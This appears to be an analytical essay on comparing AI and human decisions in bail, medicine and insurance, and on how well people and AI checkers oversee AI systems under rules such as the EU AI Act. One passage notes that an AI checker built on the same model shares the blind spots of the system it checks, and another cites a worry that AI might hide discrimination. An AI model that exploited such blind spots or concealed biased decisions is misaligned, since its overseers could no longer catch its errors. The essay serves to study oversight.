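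In Dane County, even with this uncertainty, the algorithm alone would clearly have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. The judge's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio tested. An earlier version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), also found that the algorithm had a higher overall error rate than the judge when the outcome was new violent crime.

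The Dane County study and the study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared different things, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues let a machine-learning algorithm jail as many people as the judges did. In the Dane County cases where the judge decided without the formula, the formula recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. A strict algorithm will recommend bail unnecessarily in many cases even if it ranks people by risk quite well, and a more lenient threshold might have improved the formula's results. The Dane County analysis also used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method.

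*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah, which some of the same researchers ran with the same risk scores. When judges could not see the algorithm's recommendation, they imposed cash bail where it advised release in 53% of all cases. When they could see it, the figure was 46%. An algorithm that is too strict for one county can therefore be more lenient than the judges in another. Whether showing judges the recommendations was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of cash bail against the harm of crime. The more harm one attributes to bail, the better the recommendations look.

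Imai and colleagues also question what a bail study should count as a mistake. The Dane County analysis treats cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime after release without it. But some people would be rearrested even with cash bail, and it could make others more likely to offend, perhaps because they lose a job during a few weeks in jail. Two defendants with the same 40% risk may therefore need different decisions, but a score that predicts only what happens after release would be the same for both.

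### Unequal information

A comparison can also go wrong if one side has more information. In many medical studies, the model reads a written case that includes cues a clinician has already gathered. This gives the model a large advantage if noticing those cues is the hard part of the task.

Suppose that one sign, such as a slight yellowing of the eyes, is the key to a diagnosis. When the sign is in the notes, doctors diagnose 80% of patients correctly and an AI model diagnoses 90% correctly. When it is missing from the notes, both get 30% right. In a clinic, doctors notice the sign in 80% of the patients who have it. The model can only exchange messages with patients, and the sign comes up in 30% of those cases.

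| Who gathers the information | Who makes the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the written case | Doctor | 80% |
| Already in the written case | AI model | 90% |
| Doctor | Doctor | 70% |
| Doctor | AI model | 78% |
| AI model | AI model | 48% |

The figures are invented, but they show how a model could outscore a doctor by ten points on a written test and still do far worse than the doctor when it works alone. The written test is useful here because it correctly suggests that this clinic would make fewer mistakes if doctors examined patients and the model then suggested diagnoses.

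The imbalance can also favor people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, on the Dane County cases, and it too imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. But it received only the 12 facts about each arrestee that the risk formula used, while the judge could have learned other facts at the hearing. Llama 3 was also far weaker than current models, so its result is weak evidence of what a newer system could do with the whole file.

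Utah's procedure makes it easier to give an AI system the same information the judges had. Judges there made the first bail decision online, without a hearing, from the charges, the arresting officer's written account and whatever criminal history they looked up. Imai and colleagues obtained all this material, so researchers could compare an AI system's decisions with the judges' on the same files, although the missing outcomes would remain a problem.

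Whether both sides should get the same information depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out which side reasons better, researchers should give both the same facts. To find out whether a clinic should use a system, they should let each side gather information as it would in practice, and count the time and money this takes. A study that gives doctors only a text summary may be fair to the model and still underestimate the doctors whom the model's users would otherwise see.

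### Experts who grade the answers

Bail researchers can at least look up whether police rearrested someone, but in much of medicine the patient gets better and nobody learns exactly what was wrong. Researchers then ask experts to grade the answers, which measures agreement with the experts and not necessarily whether the answers are right. If the experts are right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, a system that is always right would score 90%, while a system that gave the same answers as the experts, including their mistakes, would score 100% and be right only 90% of the time.

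A study of virtual urgent care in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* shows how much can depend on the graders. It tested K Health's AI tool, which asks patients about 25 questions in a chat, reads their medical records and recommends a diagnosis and treatment before they see a doctor online. Shahriar reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that the graders rated the AI's recommendations as optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases, compared with 79% for the doctors' decisions. The AI and the doctor differed in some way in 199 of the 461 visits. In 111 of these, the graders found inadequate or potentially harmful advice, which came from the doctor in 71 visits and the AI in 40.

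Shahriar, a doctor who was finishing his hospital training when he wrote the critique, points out that the graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health also took part in the analysis and grading, and eight of its employees were among the study's authors. A grader who expects the AI to do well may unintentionally grade it more generously. Hiding the source, as the emergency-room study of OpenAI's o1 did, prevents graders from favoring one side because of its name, though they can still be wrong.

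The choice of cases may have helped the AI as well. The researchers left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, because the tool was not confident enough to make a recommendation. The doctors had to treat those patients anyway. We can't tell from the remaining visits how either side would have done on the excluded ones, but a comparison is poor when only one side can skip cases. The doctors had advantages too. They talked to the patients after the AI did and could see its recommendations before the visit, so this was not a test against unaided doctors. The researchers concluded only that a well-designed tool could improve decisions about common complaints, and the evidence supports that.

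A laboratory test or a later outcome is usually a better standard than a grader's opinion, though people often influence those too. Diagnosing celiac disease requires a sample of the small intestine, but a pathologist still has to recognize the damage in it. Rearrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If officers patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will be rearrested more often for the same behavior, and an algorithm that learns this pattern will seem better at predicting crime than it is.

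### Noise

Graders and decision-makers are also inconsistent. Two people may judge the same case differently, and one person may judge it differently on different occasions. Behavioral scientists call both kinds of variation noise. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the 2018 bail study, says that in criminal justice different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's treatment of cases varies from day to day.

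Noise is hard to measure from court records because each case normally goes to one judge. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* draws on half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges, but even this many decisions don't show what a second judge would have decided for the same applicant. Researchers can compare judges' average decisions if cases reach them at random. They can also try to predict rulings before the judge hears the case. If their predictions are very accurate without the facts that should matter, the hearing probably changes little.

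In a direct audit, several people judge the same case. The urgent care study did this incidentally, because two doctors graded each of the 199 visits where the AI and the treating doctor differed. In 114 of them (57%), the graders disagreed by at least two steps on a four-step scale, for example when one called a recommendation optimal and the other inadequate. Such large disagreements were rare when the AI and the treating doctor agreed, so 57% is not a general rate of disagreement among doctors. But it is high for mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and a different pair of graders might have noticeably changed the study's result.

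Noise makes the choice of human participants partly a matter of luck. It also adds to error in its own right. If a judgment is a number, such as a payment or a sentence, its average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and noise is the standard deviation around that average. Suppose an insurance claim is worth $1,000. The company's adjusters offer $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $200, and an AI model always offers $1,100. The adjusters have no bias but an average squared error of 40,000, while the model has no noise and an average squared error of 10,000, so its offers are usually closer to the right amount.

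A model's answers can be noisy too. Ben-Michael and colleagues set Llama 3 to always give the same answer to the same text, but its answer could still change if someone reworded the text. How often language models called a speaker a liar varied greatly with the instructions. A fair audit should therefore repeat each case for the AI too, with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer.

### Shared errors

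Consistency can also be a disadvantage. If the adjusters and the model each handle 1,000 of these claims, the adjusters' errors mostly cancel out, so their total payment is typically within about $6,000 of the right amount. The model's errors all go in the same direction, so it overpays by a total of $100,000.

Something similar can happen with diagnoses. Suppose a hospital's doctors and an AI model both get 10% of diagnoses wrong, so that each would make 100 mistakes on average in 1,000 cases. How far the actual number is likely to be from 100 depends on whether the mistakes tend to occur together:

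standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

Here n is the number of cases, p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two cases. If the doctors' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so the doctors will nearly always make between 70 and 130 mistakes. If the model's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 134.

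A correlation of 0.2 between errors means that if the AI got one patient wrong, the chance that it got another wrong would rise from 10% to 28%. Errors could be correlated in this way if a laboratory changed how it reports results and the AI misread every new report. If the errors followed a beta-binomial distribution, a common statistical model for correlated errors, the AI would have a more than 25% chance of making fewer than 10 mistakes and about a 9% chance of making more than 300. If the errors were independent, it would practically never make 300.

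Even a large test may give an imprecise estimate of a model's long-run error rate. If all 1,000 test cases come from the same hospital and month, and their errors correlate at 0.2, the estimate is about as precise as one from five independent cases. Adding another 1,000 cases from that hospital and month would hardly help. Developers would learn more from fewer patients spread over many hospitals and several years.

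If each mistake does the same harm no matter how many others occur, the doctors and the model still do equal harm on average. The variation matters when mistakes make each other worse, as when hundreds of missed infections fill an intensive care unit at once, or when the mistakes all fall on one group of patients. Shared errors have the advantage of leaving a pattern. An engineer who finds the misread laboratory reports can correct the problem everywhere, while a hospital with 50 doctors may have to correct 50 different habits.

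People don't make fully independent mistakes either. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines may all miss an unusual form of a disease. Even a correlation of 0.02 between their errors would raise the standard deviation from 9.5 to about 43. Using several AI models could reduce the risk from any one model, but less so if their developers trained them on similar material. Researchers can estimate how far errors overlap by giving several doctors and several models the same varied set of cases and recording which cases each gets wrong, as well as how many.

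## People as overseers of AI

Lawmakers who have doubts about an AI system often allow it on condition that a person checks its output. Safety then depends on that person's ability to spot the system's mistakes, and being good at the underlying job doesn't guarantee that ability. A doctor who diagnoses patients well alone may still accept a plausible wrong answer from an AI system.

### What European law requires

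The best-known rule on human oversight is *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. If a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police and border control.

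These duties do not apply yet. Under an amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit, education and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety rules. The first date is 16 months later than originally planned, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026). Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use an older hiring tool for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

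Bauer points out that Article 14 requires overseers to have an ability that a regulator can hardly observe. An inspector can confirm that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not that the overseer would notice a mistake. The article also doesn't specify what share of a system's errors an overseer should catch, or how many correct outputs they may wrongly change.

### Green's argument

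Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that most overseers can do the job. His *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that a person must keep discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an agency can add an employee who clicks "approve". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about the EU's data protection law, and compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. It suggests asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. Britain's data regulator has said that rubber-stamping a decision does not exempt it from the law, but someone still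 has to detect the rubber-stamping.

Green's more important claim is that real discretion often fails too, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition trusted it too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Some American judges trust algorithms too little. Judges there frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

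The managers who overruled a hiring test, and most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score, fit Green's account. But about a tenth of those judges did better than the algorithm, and the doctors who treated patients with bleeding knew things that their risk score left out. Green himself cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence supports his view that governments shouldn't assume oversight works, but it also shows that oversight can work.

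Green also argues that an ineffective check can be worse than none. Because of the check, an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have rejected, and the employee who approved the output can then be blamed. Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. He wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human check works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. Reviewing this evidence seems a better use of human judgment, since reviewers with a thousand past results can see patterns that an official with one file and five minutes can't. But the reviewers could also make mistakes, and a popular algorithm might get approval on weak evidence.

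### When an overseer reduces errors

An overseer reduces errors only if they fix more than they introduce. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The overseer fixes 40% of the errors, which is 20, but also overturns 3% of the 950 correct outputs, which is 28.5. That leaves 58.5 errors, more than the AI system made by itself.

In general, an overseer reduces the number of errors if:

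(share of errors fixed) × (AI error rate) > (share of correct outputs overturned) × (1 − AI error rate)

In the example, the overseer breaks even when they overturn about 2.1% of the correct outputs (20 out of 950). The next table shows results for the same overseer with a weaker and a stronger AI system.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors fixed (40%) | Correct outputs overturned (3%) | Errors left | Break-even rate of wrongful overrides |
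|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 | 10% |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 0.4% |

The overseer clearly helps with the weakest system but more than triples the errors of the strongest. Oversight therefore gets harder as AI improves, even if the overseer's skill stays the same. That skill may also decline, because people who rarely see errors get little practice at recognizing them.

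Counting errors is misleading if some do more harm than others. An overseer who corrects 20 of 50 AI errors but spoils 28.5 correct outputs does more good than harm if an AI error is at least 1.43 times as bad as a spoiled output (28.5 divided by 20). Suppose the AI system's mistakes are all missed illnesses, each causing 10 units of harm, and the overseer's are all needless tests, each causing 1. The overseer then prevents 200 units of harm and causes 28.5. If the two kinds of mistake are swapped, the overseer prevents 20 units and causes 285.

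Oversight also takes time that staff could use for other work. At five minutes a case, checking 1,000 cases takes about 83 hours, or roughly four hours for each error fixed. A hospital might prevent more harm by using those hours to care for patients.

We can learn little about how well overseers check a system's output from how often they approve it. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending emails, often ask the user for permission before they act. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. One user refuses those 50, while another refuses 50 at random and stops only two or three of the harmful ones. Both users approve 95% of requests. To find out whether its users are careful, a company would have to measure the share of harmful requests they refuse.

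### Experiments with people and AI together

Automation bias can make people act on a wrong output, or fail to act because the system did not raise an alarm. Bauer describes a 2023 experiment by Wang et al. in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

This figure is the share of errors that came from automation bias, so it doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians worse. Imagine clinicians who make 20 errors in 100 scans when working alone and 11 with AI help. If 5 of the 11 came from accepting a wrong output, automation bias would account for 45.5% of their errors, even though the AI had nearly halved the total. The figure does suggest that clinicians who know how to read a scan can miss many of an AI system's mistakes.

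The broadest evidence on oversight comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most resembled human oversight.

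People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than AI, but fell 0.54 short of AI alone where AI was better.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The AI system was right 73% of the time on both.

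| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the participants made the final decisions, the gap between the first and last columns is the number of errors they fixed minus the number they introduced. They introduced four more errors than they fixed for every 100 reviews, but fixed 17 more than they introduced for every 100 birds. Since the AI system was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference probably came from what the participants could contribute.

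Spotting fake reviews is a kind of lie detection, and 55% accuracy is about typical for people at that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If this hypothesis is right, people's weak ability at a task undermines the case for having them oversee the AI as well as the case for having them make the decisions themselves.

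Comparing a combination of people and AI with whichever scored higher alone makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. Suppose people and AI are each truly right 70% of the time, but each measured score is off by about three percentage points at random. The higher of the two scores will average about 71.7%, so a combination that is also truly right 70% of the time will appear to fall short. This bias can't explain much of the loss where AI was far ahead of people.

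Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

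Neither review shows that a hospital should remove its doctors. If the law or the nature of the work requires a person to decide, the alternative to a person with AI is a person without it, and AI usually helps. The loss matters to an organisation that could let the AI decide alone but adds a person in the hope of making it safer.

There is still little evidence about doctors who work with language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that ran the MRI experiment) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured accuracy in diagnosis or interpretation. Together they suggest that doctors with a model are right 1.59 times as often as doctors without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is nearly useless.

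On two other results, which were combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, doctors with a model gained 4.9 percentage points. A similar new study would probably show a change somewhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Doctors with a model saved no time overall. Their documents were better written, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%, so the doctors apparently missed many errors when checking. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a doctor did not always improve the results.

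### Better ways to organize the check

An overseer who checks every output spends most of their time on ones that are already correct. Suppose the AI system with 50 errors can identify the 200 cases it is least sure about, and these contain 30 of the errors. If the overseer checks only those cases, still fixing 40% of errors and overturning 3% of correct outputs, they fix 12 errors and introduce about 5. This leaves about 43 errors, fewer than the original 50, whereas checking everything leaves 58.5. It also takes a fifth of the time.

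This works only if the system is reliably less certain about the cases it gets wrong. No one checks the 20 errors it makes with confidence, and some of them may be the most serious. An auditor could review a random sample of the confident cases to see how bad those errors are.

People and AI can also do different parts of a task, as when a doctor examines the patient and an AI system then suggests a diagnosis. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate subtasks in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the labor was associated with better results, whether the combination was compared with people alone or with the better of people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such experiments may also differ from the others in other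 ways.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to give people an explanation of the AI's output. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference. In 2026, they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Explanations could help people find flaws in an answer, but could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Overseers can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Suppose a doctor answers the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 80% right, both among the questions the AI got right and among those it got wrong. They disagree on 40 of the 50 questions the AI got wrong and 190 of the 950 it got right. If the doctor's answer always prevailed, there would be 200 errors. But if a specialist investigates the 230 disagreements and resolves 90% of them correctly, 23 errors remain among them, plus the 10 questions that the doctor and the AI both got wrong.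 The total is 33, compared with 50 for the AI alone.

A fairly weak judge can therefore still be useful for flagging cases to check again, as a doctor's gut feeling can be. The specialist has to be right about more than 83% of the disagreements to improve on the AI. The method also takes a lot of the doctor's time, since the doctor does the whole job before checking anything. It makes most sense where mistakes do serious harm, or on a sample of cases when a hospital wants to know how often its doctors would disagree with the AI.

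Overseers also need suitable working conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account by Sterz et al. of what makes an overseer effective. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own actions (which a very tired person may lack) and the motivation to do the job well. Article 14 deals mostly with power and knowledge, so a bored overseer who can stop the system and has been told how it works could satisfy much of it and still catch very few problems.

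Faas and colleagues asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clearer idea of their role, more insight into how the AI reached its grades, and contact with other overseers. The workshops help explain why oversight is unpleasant, but they did not test whether the participants' ideas would help anyone catch more errors.

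An institution can test its own overseers by mixing cases whose correct answers it already knows into their work. If an overseer reviews 100 planted errors and 1,000 planted correct outputs, the institution can calculate what share of each the overseer refuses. The planted cases need to resemble real ones, and nobody should act on them. Planted errors may also keep overseers alert, but could make them too suspicious if errors seem more common than they are.

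### The dispute over AI-aided doctors

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. The article rejects the common view that the best care will come from doctors who use AI. It argues that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better than doctors at one of these tasks, adding a doctor to correct its mistakes will probably make the results worse.

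Emanuel and his co-authors rely partly on the 2024 review of 106 experiments and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform medical AI alone. Medical Economics reports that they give two reasons. People, especially experts, often distrust advice from algorithms, even after learning that it is more accurate. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose their own skills, as researchers have already observed among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI help. Both reasons bear on the overseer condition, because distrust leads doctors to overturn more correct outputs and lost skill means they fix fewer errors.

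The article compares medicine to chess, where AI alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while an AI system in a clinic may depend on a doctor to notice how a patient looks. Even if doctors shouldn't overrule an AI system, they may still need to examine patients for it.

The most striking comparison in epocrates' summary, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), comes from the 2023 diagnosis experiment, in which GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who could consult it. Those doctors did not review the model's finished diagnosis and decide whether to approve it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many correct diagnoses an overseer would overturn. Perhaps many of the doctors asked the model poor questions, or hardly any.

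Nearly all the evidence also comes from written cases or simulated patients, a limitation acknowledged in the article. One exception is a 2023 randomized trial of an AI voice assistant that adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients who used it reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it in the usual way. The result is impressive, but the task was narrow and had frequent measurements. The trial compared the assistant with standard care, not with the same assistant under a doctor's supervision.

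The paper makes an exception for radiology, where it argues that people and AI together still work best because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. It also sets aside the meta-analysis of 83 studies by Takita and colleagues, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The paper's own evidence also includes outdated models, but this is less of a problem than it looks, because newer models are generally better. It's less clear that results from older models apply to how well doctors will oversee newer ones.

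Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the article, have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their interest is a reason to look closely at which studies the article includes and leaves out. However, Vaccaro and colleagues independently found that people tend to worsen the results of an AI system that is better than they are.

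Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the American Medical Association responded within days by publishing a framework in which doctors remain central to care, with lasting responsibility for human connection, clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also denied that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practicing medicine, which he called "an art".

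Whyte is right that the five tasks are not all of medicine. A patient with chest pain may need someone to insert a tube or restart their heart, and the JAMA article accepts that physical procedures still require people. But Whyte's remarks don't show whether a doctor's review makes an AI diagnosis more accurate, which is a separate question from what patients would prefer. The AMA also has an interest in keeping doctors central.

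A stronger reply, from Ranji, is that hospitals have spent decades improving things they can measure, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, and have often found that patients did no better. AI could likewise improve these measures without helping patients. In a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a decision-support system based on a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it did not reduce treatment failures.

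The Kenyan trial is good evidence against assuming that better records lead to healthier patients. It is weaker evidence against AI working alone, because clinicians still made the decisions. A supporter of the JAMA article could even suggest that the clinicians ignored good advice. Ranji mainly asks for trials that measure patients' health and safety. That request applies equally to AI-aided doctors, whose superiority the AMA mostly takes for granted.

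The most useful trial would randomly assign similar patients to AI alone, to AI with a doctor who can overrule it, or to a doctor who can consult AI. It would record every override and what happens to each patient. Such a trial is hard to run because current rules on liability, regulation and payment largely assume that a clinician is in charge. Until someone runs one, the claim that doctors will soon make AI care worse is plausible for tasks done from written information and much less certain for a whole visit. The JAMA article predicts only that autonomous AI will be ready for some, perhaps many, such tasks by 2030.

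### AI systems as overseers

If people are unreliable overseers, developers can use a second AI system to check the first, but that system must also be reliable. It doesn't get bored and can check the thousandth case as thoroughly as the first. However, it may miss the same kinds of errors as the system it checks, especially if both use the same underlying model.

Suppose 25 of the first system's 50 errors come from a weakness that the checker shares. The checker fixes 10% of those errors and 70% of the other 25, for a total of 20, as many as the human overseer fixed. If it overturns only 1% of the 950 correct outputs, it introduces 9.5 errors, so 39.5 remain. That is fewer than the first system's 50, and far fewer than the 58.5 that remain with the human overseer. Without the shared weakness, 24.5 would remain.

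Of the 39.5 remaining errors, 22.5 are shared errors that the checker missed. Running the checker again will probably not find them. A person might, if people easily notice that kind of mistake, as they did with the birds. A checker from another developer might also help.

Bauer's model of liability contracts includes a simple formula for this problem:

chance of establishing a failure = (basic chance) × (1 − overlap × common share)

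The overlap measures how much the system and its checker rely on the same underlying model, and the common share is the fraction of AI errors that such models have in common. In an invented example with a basic chance of 80%, an overlap of 0.5 and a common share of 0.6, the chance falls to 56%. The formula is an assumption about how errors overlap, but it shows why a buyer should ask which model the checker uses.

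*AutoAnalysis* is an example of AI oversight. AI agents searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the results. Another agent, built on a model from a different family, then reviewed a random sample of their work and largely agreed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this agreement does not prove accuracy, because the agents could have misread the same paper in the same way.

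The researchers also checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages. They call this a sanity check, which is fair because even if a sample of 30 contains no mistakes, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. A test of whether people or AI systems are better at finding such errors would have to give both the same papers, establish the correct answers independently, and count false alarms as well as errors found.

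People and AI can also check in sequence. In the example, the AI checker objects to 29.5 outputs, 20 wrong and 9.5 right. If a person examines only these and judges 90% of them correctly, they fix 18 errors and introduce about one, leaving about 33 errors. They review about 30 cases instead of 1,000, and about two-thirds of those cases contain an error. The person therefore has more time for each case and gets much more practice at recognizing mistakes, but never sees the errors that both AI systems missed.

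## What poor human performance does and does not prove

When a critic points out a fault in an AI system, a common reply is that people have it too. For example, AI systems are opaque, but judges don't fully know their own reasons either, and doctors also make mistakes, as AI systems do. The strength of this reply depends on the fault and on what the critic wants done about it.

### The double-standard argument

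The best-known version of the reply concerns transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) objected to proposals to make AI systems reveal more about their decisions than anyone asks of people. They criticised, among others, a UK House of Lords committee that wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate.

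Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their reasoning in two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, the demand that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Therefore the demand is mistaken.

The case for premise 1 rests mostly on evidence about people. A deep-learning system adjusts a huge number of connections during training, and even its developers can't tell from them why it refused someone a loan. But a bank manager who refuses a loan may not know the real reason either. The manager might cite the applicant's income after reacting mainly to an unshaven face. Judges have to give reasons, but a judge may decide which outcome seems fair and then search for a precedent to justify it. Research that Zerilli and colleagues cite found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges about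 as much as jurors.

They still think AI systems should give the kind of explanations people give each other. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house. A complete description of her brain would be no use to them. Similarly, a car insurer's program could show a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest price if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night. Developers can find this out by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes, without understanding the network inside.

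One objection is that an algorithm may judge millions of people, while a loan officer judges a few hundred. Zerilli and colleagues answer that high stakes call for a high standard whether a person or a machine decides, and that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country. For decisions such as parole, they would require regular independent reviews of both human and machine performance. This suggests that a regulator can end a double standard either by asking less of AI or by asking more of people, though people who use the argument seldom draw that conclusion. For example, a parole board may need a yearly audit if a parole algorithm does.

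Hill rejects premise 2. He argues that hidden human reasoning is less dangerous than hidden machine reasoning, because it is similar from person to person and we have long experience of it. AI systems, by contrast, develop quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. His extreme example is an AI system that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do. His more ordinary worry is that an AI system might invent new ways to discriminate and to hide it, whereas people are racist in fairly predictable ways.

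Some evidence supports the ordinary worry. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a disparity in how language models treated job candidates. The disparity was not apparent when the models assessed each résumé individually, so an employer who had tested them only that way would have missed it.

Zerilli and colleagues could answer that Hill has made a case for testing rather than transparency. Researchers can find a disparity like this by comparing answers, without looking inside the models. Asking the models for reasons might not have helped, since Hill himself points out that an AI system can offer plausible reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Human reasoning is also less uniform than he suggests, given how differently two judges can treat the same type of defendant.

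This answer works well for a system that does a narrow job on familiar cases. It works less well for unfamiliar cases, because testers can only try situations they have thought of. We trust a competent doctor not to do anything bizarre in a new situation because we know a lot about people in general, but we have no comparable knowledge of a new AI system. So Hill is right that AI should sometimes have to meet a higher standard of evidence. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard of transparency for two kinds of situation. But none of this shows that a hospital should choose a less accurate system just because its workings are easier to inspect.

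### From transparency to accuracy

A similar argument about accuracy would go like this:

1. The AI system makes no more mistakes than the people who do the task now.
2. If so, it is wrong to reject the system because of its mistakes.

Therefore it is wrong to reject the system because of its mistakes.

Evidence that people do a task badly can't establish premise 1 by itself, because it doesn't show that AI does the task well. In lie detection, for example, people do badly and so do some AI models.

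Premise 2 is more plausible here than in the argument about transparency, because a mistaken diagnosis does the same harm whoever makes it. It still needs qualifying, because a person and an AI system with the same error rate can harm different people, and the AI system's mistakes are more likely to happen all at once. There is also little reason to replace people with a system that is only as good, unless it is cheaper or faster.

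Zerilli and colleagues accept one exception to their own argument. If AI could become far more accurate and less biased than people, they think regulators would probably be justified in holding it to a stricter standard. But a stricter standard can lead to more errors if it delays a system that is already better than people. Suppose doctors get 20 of every 100 diagnoses wrong and an AI system gets 8 wrong, but a regulator refuses to allow the system until it gets no more than 5 wrong. While patients wait, they suffer 12 more errors per 100 diagnoses than they would with the existing system. The improved system then prevents 3 more errors per 100 than the existing one would have, so it takes four years of use to make up for each year of waiting.

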